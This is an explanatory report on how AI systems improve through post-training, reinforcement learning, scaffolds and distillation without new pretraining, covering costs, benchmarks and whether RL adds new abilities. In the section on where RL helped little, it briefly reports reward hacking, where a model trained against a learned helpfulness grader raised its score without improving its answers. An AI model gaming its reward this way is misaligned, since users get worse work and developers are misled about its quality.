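# AI improvements that need no new pretraining, and whether they can sustain a feedback loop

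## What can be improved in an AI system without pretraining it again?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. The AI systems that now write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer combine such a model with further training and software that make it useful. Developers build these systems in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and from extra computation at the time of use. How far can a system improve in these ways without new pretraining? And could AI systems that do AI research keep improving by these means alone?

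### From raw text to a working agent

A model uses billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a document but is unreliable at following instructions or using tools.

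Fine-tuning on examples usually comes next. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but the text consists of instructions with good responses, or problems with worked solutions. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts its weights to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it answers to copy. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the steps in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. If the grader is an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tasks, the tools for acting on them and the grader together form an RL environment.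 In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. The training program discarded tasks on which all the attempts passed or all failed, because equal scores leave no better attempt to learn from.

The finished model still only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, is the code that turns it into an agent. It gives the model a prompt and a set of tools, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back as new input, and keeps notes until the task ends.

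Most developers keep the length of each stage to themselves. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its data, code and training logs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give this schedule for a model with 32 billion weights:

| Stage | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens on 512 chips, later 1,024 | about 44.5 days |
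| Mid-training (specialised text) | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, 512 chips each | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension (longer documents) | 100 billion tokens on 1,024 chips | about 1 day |
| Fine-tuning on examples | four trial runs, 256 chips each | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | trial runs on 64 chips each | 18 hours per set of trials, several days in practice |
| Reinforcement learning | final runs for the first release | about 5 days |
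| Further reinforcement learning, after the release | 224 chips | 21 days |

The work up to the first release took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is tiny next to a leading company's budget, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. Even the 21-day continuation of RL used only a little over a tenth as many chip-hours as pretraining.

### Five routes to a better system

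Developers can improve the systems they build on an existing base model through post-training, better scaffolds, more inference-time compute, synthetic data and distillation.

Post-training changes a model's weights, and one round takes days to weeks. The cost varies widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent $294,000 on training its reasoning model R1, CTV News reported. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that pretraining the base model for R1 cost about $5.3 million. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on a reinforcement learning run for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model. The run raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6.

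Prices like these can mislead because they cover only the run that worked. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the computation behind Olmo 3, including failed runs, comparisons and searches for good settings. These failed runs, comparisons and searches took more than 91% of the chip-hours in every post-training stage, compared with 68.5% in pretraining.

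Changing a scaffold does not change the model's weights. A developer can rewrite a prompt, add a tool or reorganise the agent's memory, and the next request can use the new version. Most of the work is writing and testing the code. Epoch AI's 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covered scaffolds, prompting, tool use, methods of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. It expressed their benefits as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The one-time cost was below 10% of the cost of pretraining in every case and often below 0.1%.

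Inference-time compute is computation spent when the model answers. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning first, or make many attempts from which a selection method picks one. This requires no training run or change to the weights, but the extra computation is repeated for every answer. In Epoch AI's survey, most techniques did not change running costs, while a few multiplied them by up to about 100. In practice, this approach relies on RL, which trains models to reason at length. During RL, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. For the 32-billion-weight version, generating these attempts used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to that version.

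Synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models produce, improves a system only when someone trains the system on it, which changes the weights. Generating the data can itself take a lot of computing. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate examples and filter tasks. Those chips are weaker than the Nvidia chips used for training, so emissions are a fairer comparison than hours. Morrison and colleagues estimate that data generation emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs together, including pretraining.

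Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which changes the student's weights. In 2026 it became a common way to finish post-training. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on post-training at Ai2, describe the pattern in the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. A developer trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. A general student then attempts tasks itself, and the specialist in each field supplies the probabilities the student should have assigned at each token. DeepSeek and the makers of Nemotron 3 Ultra have used more than ten teachers. The cost of a round includes training those teachers, and few public figures cover the full process. Xiaomi's breakdown of its RL costs, for example, covers attempts, grading and weight updates but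 not the distillation that followed.

### Border cases

Some training, mainly mid-training, falls between pretraining and the five routes. Mid-training has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses "any phase between pretraining and post-training" as a working definition. It usually means more text prediction on a smaller, more specialised mixture of data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, name mathematics, coding, reasoning and long documents as its targets.

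Later training stages use fewer tokens than pretraining, but some are still large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and long-context training, and 45 billion in post-training. For SmolLM3 the figures were 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion, so its mid-training and long-context training used 40% as many tokens as pretraining.

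Developers classify mid-training differently. Ettinger and colleagues treat it as part of building the base model, so the model that Ai2 releases as "Olmo 3 Base" has already been through it. Lambert counts it as post-training. Here, new pretraining means starting training again from scratch. Mid-training starts from existing weights, so it counts as an improvement without new pretraining, but it is expensive and should be mentioned separately wherever it contributes to a result.

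The same goes for continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on new text, perhaps about recent events or an unfamiliar field. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) note that further training can make a model lose abilities it already had, and that adding a skill after post-training means rerunning or adjusting each of the later stages. They write that retraining from scratch with the new skill included is the most reliable option, but expensive.

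### An example: OLMoE

OLMoE is a small language model from Ai2 with 7 billion weights, about 1 billion of which are active at a time. Ai2 pretrained it on 5 trillion tokens and released a second version a few months after the first. Lambert reports in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that the average score on Ai2's post-training evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between the two versions "without touching the majority of pretraining". He compares this to Formula 1 racing, where teams begin the year with a new chassis and engine and then spend the season improving the aerodynamics. Lambert says the best teams gain more within a season than from one chassis to the next.

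Ai2's *OLMoE, meet iOS* (2025) explains that the second version differed from the first in its mid-training mixture and its post-training recipe. The new recipe consisted of fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed, so OLMoE is an example of improvement without new pretraining only if mid-training doesn't count as pretraining.

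The gain was also uneven across tests. The table in Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct* shows a smaller rise in the average than Lambert reports, from 38.4 to 45.6. Lambert's figures match the average of the ten tests other than the two coding tests, and the new version did slightly worse on coding.

| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average) | 51.4 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.4 | 72.4 |
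| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 45.3 | 66.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 58.9 | 54.4 |

Safety accounts for almost a third of the rise from 35 to 48. Mathematics and instruction-following improved a great deal, while scores on the knowledge tests barely moved. The gains also came at different stages of training. On GSM8K, the new version scored 55.7 after fine-tuning, 64.6 after preference tuning and 72.4 after RL. On MATH, the whole improvement came with fine-tuning, and RL did not change the score.

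### Why the length of a round matters

Quick rounds of improvement would matter most in what researchers call a software feedback loop, where AI systems improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips and the improved systems then do the next round. Each round involves finding an improvement and building it into the systems that do the research. If the improvement concerns pretraining, building it in requires a new training run, which takes about three months according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research organisation. Better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient running of the model can be added almost at once, and perhaps fine-tuning can too. Fitting more rounds into a year would make any acceleration show sooner. In Forethought's simple growth model, retraining makes the loop take about three times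 as long if training runs initially last 100 days.

However, a short training run does not guarantee a short turn of the feedback loop. Post-training Olmo 3 took about nine days, but Timbers, on Interconnects, puts the time between DeepSeek's release of R1 and Ai2's own reasoning model at about nine months, a period that also included work on a new base model. If experiments use most of the computing in post-training, as they did for Olmo 3, AI systems would have to speed up the experiments as well as the final run.

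Speed would also matter little if the gains were small, so their size needs to be measured, preferably on work that resembles AI research. An average like OLMoE's is a poor guide to that because a safety score can raise it by several points. It matters just as much whether the gains compound, with each round making the next one larger or faster, or only add up. The base model may also limit the total improvement, in which case a loop that began with quick rounds would eventually have to wait for the next pretraining run.

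## How much did reinforcement learning add to fixed base models in 2024 and 2025?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which popularized the term "reasoning model" for models that learn through RL to reason at length before they answer. On AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems and the full version of o1 solved 74%.

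But two models with different names may also have different base models, and then nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jump came from RL. The useful comparisons are between the same base model with and without RL training. DeepSeek provided the best of these in January 2025, when it published R1 and described how it had made the model. Newer systems have since overtaken R1 and o1, but their scores remain some of the clearest evidence of what RL can add to a fixed base model.

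### How the training works

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small mathematics model. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. For their main experiment, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used groups of 16 and took 32 questions at a time.
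2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs the answer against a set of tests.
3. The training program works out each answer's advantage. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
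4. The training program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one step can go.

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the two correct answers together receive as much upward push as the six wrong ones receive downward. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

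| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or failure gets a large advantage, positive or negative. If all 8 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, choosing to divide by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The division multiplies the raw differences by about 3 when one answer in eight is correct, and by 2 when four are.

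The limit in step 4 works through a ratio, ρ: the probability that the updated model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing it. For an answer with advantage A, the training program tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε counts as the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and the correct answer with advantage 1.73. Its contribution grows until the answer has become 20% more probable, reaches about 2.08, and then stops growing, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further. For a wrong answer the push stops once the answer has become 20% less probable. Without a limit like this, a few lucky answers could distort the whole model. DeepSeek's team found that a wide clipping range worked better for them.

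A second restraint, the KL penalty, grows as the model's probabilities diverge from those of a reference copy. Keeping the original model as the reference would have limited training over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

The grader checks only the result, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also rewards any mistaken steps in a correct answer. Training has to average out these errors over a very large number of answers.

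GRPO also takes less computation than proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, because PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. The reward is hard to predict for long chains of reasoning, because the first model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. When Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning.

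### DeepSeek's base model before and after

DeepSeek made an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, V3-Base. The company skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples, so RL is the only difference between the two models. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the report gave 71.0%.) Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 86.7%.

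The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The average length jumped too, so part of the improvement comes from writing more. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the run, though "wait" was rare until about step 8,000.

Hard problems account for most of the improvement. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, R1-Zero reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easier grades early on and stayed there. On the hardest grade, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

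The starting score of 15.6% probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was. Base models are bad at following instructions, so some of the early rise may come from the model learning to put its answer where the grader looks for it. For a usable product, a fairer starting point is DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base. Its post-training included some RL, but not the long reasoning run. The final R1 also starts from V3-Base and combines two rounds of fine-tuning with two rounds of RL.

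| Test | V3-Base | V3 (ordinary post-training) | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 (full recipe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | – | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
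| Aider (code editing) | – | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

RL alone roughly doubled V3's mathematics score and added 17 points on science questions. It hardly changed how well the model repaired real software, and it made the model worse at following instructions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, also mixed languages in its reasoning and produced output that was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1.

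Two more before-and-after comparisons, from R1's intermediate stages, show that what RL improved depended heavily on what the graders rewarded. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and this version scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of RL on problems with checkable answers then raised the score to 74.0%, while ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly from 77.0 to 73.2. The last round of RL used a mixture of tasks, including general requests scored by a learned model of human preferences. It raised AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3.

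V3-Base may have seen the 2024 AIME questions, because its training data runs to July 2024, after the exam took place. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, including about six million in mathematics, but Guo and colleagues concede that paraphrased questions could have slipped through. The 2025 exam is a better check because it appeared after R1's training. On average, V3 solved 3.3 of its 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3, a gap that memorised questions can't explain.

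The recipe achieved less when DeepSeek applied it to a smaller base model. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about a twentieth as many weights as V3-Base, reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after similar training. This fits DeepSeek's view that the base model already held much of the potential, but the averages can't establish whether RL creates new abilities or brings out existing ones.

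### From GPT-4o to o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared GPT-4o with two versions of its first reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
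| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The pattern is much like DeepSeek's, with the largest gains in mathematics, programming contests and physics. But OpenAI did not identify o1's base model in the announcement, so the table compares two products and can't isolate the effect of RL. OpenAI also ran o1 at its highest setting for computation per answer, which adds to the difference.

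Two other results show more about the training itself. OpenAI published a graph in which o1's AIME score rises by a similar number of points each time RL compute grows by a given factor. The company also trained the finished o1 further on programming, and the resulting model earned a rating of 1,807 in a simulated Codeforces contest, compared with 1,673 for o1. The starting weights are known in this case, and the gain is real but modest, perhaps because o1 was already good at contest programming.

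OpenAI's o3 followed about four months after o1. A graph from its launch shows ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI argues that the graph must refer to RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on it has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25% on the AIME mathematics exam. A model with that little training in total, including pretraining, could not have scored that well. According to Epoch AI, o3 improved on o1 in standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, and did much better on long software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own. These gains would be the best evidence for scaling up RL alone if o1 and o3 had the same base model, but OpenAI's graph doesn't establish that they did.

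### One set of weights, with reasoning on or off

In early 2025 some developers released models that let users turn extended reasoning on or off. One was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI lists alongside o1 and R1 as a reasoning model trained by RL. Comparing its direct answers with those from its "extended thinking" mode shows how much longer reasoning adds to a trained model, but not how much the training added, because both modes use the same RL-trained weights.

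Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) makes it possible to separate the two effects. Nvidia tested its largest model in the series, Ultra, on GPQA Diamond with reasoning on and off, both before and after RL:

| Stage | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 46.0 | 66.4 |
| After RL | 56.6 | 76.0 |

Switching reasoning on added about 20 points both before and after RL, and RL added about 10 points in either mode. Most of the difference between the two modes on this test therefore came from Nvidia's earlier fine-tuning on worked solutions from R1. RL still added something that copying R1 had not, since the final score of 76.0 is higher than R1's own 71.5. Perhaps the score rose with reasoning off because the model learned some science or better judgement that helps in short answers too, although its direct answers may also have grown longer.

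Ultra's history is more complicated than R1-Zero's. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, cut it to 253 billion weights, and repaired the damage with about 150 billion tokens of distillation and continued pretraining. All four scores in the table come after those steps, so the steps don't affect the comparison there. But comparing Llama 3.1 with the finished Ultra wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

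### What the runs cost

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the RL behind R1 cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported was much lower, and most of it went on R1-Zero:

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
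| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's RL run took a little over eight days on 512 chips. It cost about 3% of the roughly $6 million that Epoch AI gives for training DeepSeek-V3, and the whole R1 project cost about 5%. Ultra's RL run was similar in size to the whole R1 project but much smaller relative to its base model, Llama 3.1 405B. It took 140,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $280,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the run used under 1% of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

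Some RL runs were even smaller. The RL stage for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, had only 90 steps, with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems in each step. Epoch AI estimates that this took less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. However, Microsoft had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, as Nvidia had fine-tuned Ultra on reasoning from R1. Copying from an existing reasoning model saves a developer much of the work of discovering how to reason, so R1-Zero is a better guide to how much compute that discovery takes.

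DeepSeek's total also leaves out experiments, some of which the company ran on other chips with a smaller model. If experiments took the same share of chip-hours as in Olmo 3's post-training, more than 91%, the full cost would have been over $3 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the figure. Even that would be small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies were then spending to pretrain a single model, according to Epoch AI.

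Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He expected companies to increase spending on the RL stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The early runs were cheap partly because the method was new and the easiest gains were still available, so their cost is a poor guide to what the same number of points would cost later.

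### Where RL helped little

The gains were smallest in recalling facts and in general academic knowledge. o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points on physics questions but by less than 8 on biology, and by less than 3 on MMLU, where GPT-4o had already scored 88. In OpenAI's comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, people preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1 scored only modestly on it.

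Some scores also stayed low in the fields where RL did well. On LiveCodeBench, R1 solved every easy problem and 83% of the medium ones but only 34% of the hard ones. That was twice R1-Zero's 17%, so the training was still helping, but there was much room for improvement.

Much of this pattern comes from how easily answers can be graded. Matthew Barnett argued in an Epoch AI article in early 2025 that RL works best on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and pretraining has already supplied the relevant knowledge. A program can grade thousands of math answers in seconds, but a robot arm may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher, and no quick test can tell whether a video is well edited. For the same reason, Barnett doubted that reasoning models would automate all AI research within the next few years, since many research tasks depend on experimental results.

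DeepSeek made only limited use of RL on tasks that were slow or hard to check automatically. Testing a repair to a large piece of software takes a long time, so the company did little RL on software engineering, which Guo and colleagues blame for R1's small gain over V3 on real bugs. Writing has no reliable automatic check. When the team used a learned model to score helpfulness, RL raised the score without improving the answers, a problem known as reward hacking, and performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek responded by limiting RL with such graders to hundreds of steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

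Slow tests are a practical obstacle that money and engineering can reduce. If a shortage of suitable environments was all that held RL back on software work, building more of them should have brought the gains to software. Some 2026 releases fit this expectation.

### Grok 4.6 and other releases of 2026

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, about a month after its previous flagship. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as an extension of Grok 4.5 with 1.5 trillion weights. Grok 4.6's RL covered general coding, office work, web development, computer-aided design and optimising low-level code for AI chips. DeepSeek had mostly avoided such slow, many-step tasks.

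SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) compares the two versions at the same level of reasoning effort:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 15.7 | 26.0 |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 (code that maintainers would accept) | 56.6 | 61.3 |
| CursorBench 3.2 (work in a code editor) | 66.7 | 69.9 |
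| APEX-SWE (software integration and fault-finding) | 53.6 | 56.4 |

Gains of 10 to 12 points in a month are substantial, but they can't all be credited to RL. Before the final stages, SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 a longer run of what it calls supplemental training (mid-training, in this report's terms) than it gave Grok 4.5. This run used text from AI models, engineering documents and an improved training method, and the company says it produced a stronger foundation for the later stages. SpaceXAI then used Grok 4.5 to write new examples for fine-tuning, and RL came last. The published scores don't separate the effects of these steps.

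Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 also probably use the same pretrained model. SpaceXAI doesn't say so outright, but it calls Grok 4.6 an extension of Grok 4.5. Cursor, the coding-tool company that helped develop Grok 4.6, says that Grok 4.7 "uses a larger base than Grok 4.6", whereas no such change appears in the descriptions of the step from 4.5 to 4.6.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 is better evidence of what RL alone adds on this kind of work. Its 14-point gain on DeepSWE came from a single RL run that cost $2.6 million, about nine times what DeepSeek spent on R1. R1's full recipe had gained only 7 points over V3 on SWE-bench Verified. The tests differ, so comparing the gains doesn't measure progress exactly, but it shows that RL had started to produce worthwhile improvements on long software tasks, at a higher cost.

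## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out those the base model had?

Some researchers think the base model already has the abilities from pretraining, and RL makes the model use them more often (the elicitation view). Others think RL teaches the model to do things it could not do before (the acquisition view). Lambert takes the elicitation view in Interconnects, describing post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model", but he concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

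If RL only brings out abilities the base model already had, a software feedback loop that ran on RL would stall at a ceiling set by each base model, though a high ceiling could leave room for many rounds first. The loop could in principle keep going on one base model if RL adds new abilities.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a base model solves a problem once in a few hundred attempts, the ability was arguably there already and RL only made it reliable. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

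pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts (its pass@1) has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), because the chance of 256 failures in a row is 0.99^256, or about 8%. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) compares this with a problem whose success rate training has lowered to 0.01%. Its pass@256 is only 2.5%, although its pass@1 has fallen by less than one percentage point.

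Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This is unbiased, and it is steadier than drawing three attempts once and seeing whether one succeeds. A model's score on a test is the average over all the problems.

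Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves on 20% and 1% of attempts. RL raises the success rate on the first to 80% and lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion with versions of each that other researchers had trained by RL. They used six mathematics tests, with 128 attempts per problem on most of them and up to 1,024 on the hardest, and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1). The base models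 caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself and measured it along the way, on the training problems and on new ones of the same kind:

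| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Five other RL algorithms gave much the same result as GRPO. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 scored above its base model at every k, so the test can detect new abilities when a model has gained them.

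Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and their result became the standard evidence for elicitation. In this experiment, the base model could solve 69% of the new problems in 256 attempts, and the trained model solved 28% in one. So even if their result holds exactly, RL could have more than doubled the trained model's score again without solving any problem the base model couldn't.

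### Lucky guesses and cut-off answers

When k is large, a model can get the right answer by luck. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 99% of the time, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same objection to mathematics tests with short numerical answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include it about 64% of the time.

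Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME. Their programming results also show the crossover, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though the hand-checked samples are small.

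Sampling noise is a more serious difficulty. Chen Yang tested four of the same RL-trained models on 1,000 problems. The base model overtook its trained version in all four cases, but only by about 2 points, and in three cases the crossover could easily have been chance. The fourth was narrowly statistically significant, but not after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. A test with 1,000 problems often misses a gap that small, so these results don't refute the original finding.

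The length limit also matters, because an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong and base models' answers tend to be long-winded. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight model, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, and the base model never overtook the trained one. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the base model clearly overtook the trained one on the same problems.

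### ProRL and longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite of Yue's result in *ProRL* (2025). According to Strozzi's *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), ProRL training raised pass@k across the whole range of k. The trained model solved problems that its base model failed to solve at every sampling budget, including graph-colouring puzzles of sizes absent from the training data.

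The method differed in several ways. Training ran for thousands of steps instead of hundreds and covered a wide mix of tasks. The team used a KL penalty and periodically updated the reference copy, as DeepSeek had done for R1. The starting model had already learned to reason at length from R1's outputs, whereas most of Yue's mathematics comparisons started with plain base models.

Strozzi doubts results that rest on a base score of zero. In his experiment with several rounds of self-training, scores of zero after a small number of attempts were caused by too little sampling. Even a problem that the model failed in all 1,024 attempts could have a true success rate of about 0.3%.

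Chen Yang retested ProRL's model on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. The model beat its base by 11 points at pass@1 but trailed it by 2 at pass@128, a small but statistically solid reversal. The problems were all mathematics, so they don't test the graph-colouring claim. Of two larger models, each with 7 billion weights, one stayed ahead of its base at every k and the other ended level with its base.

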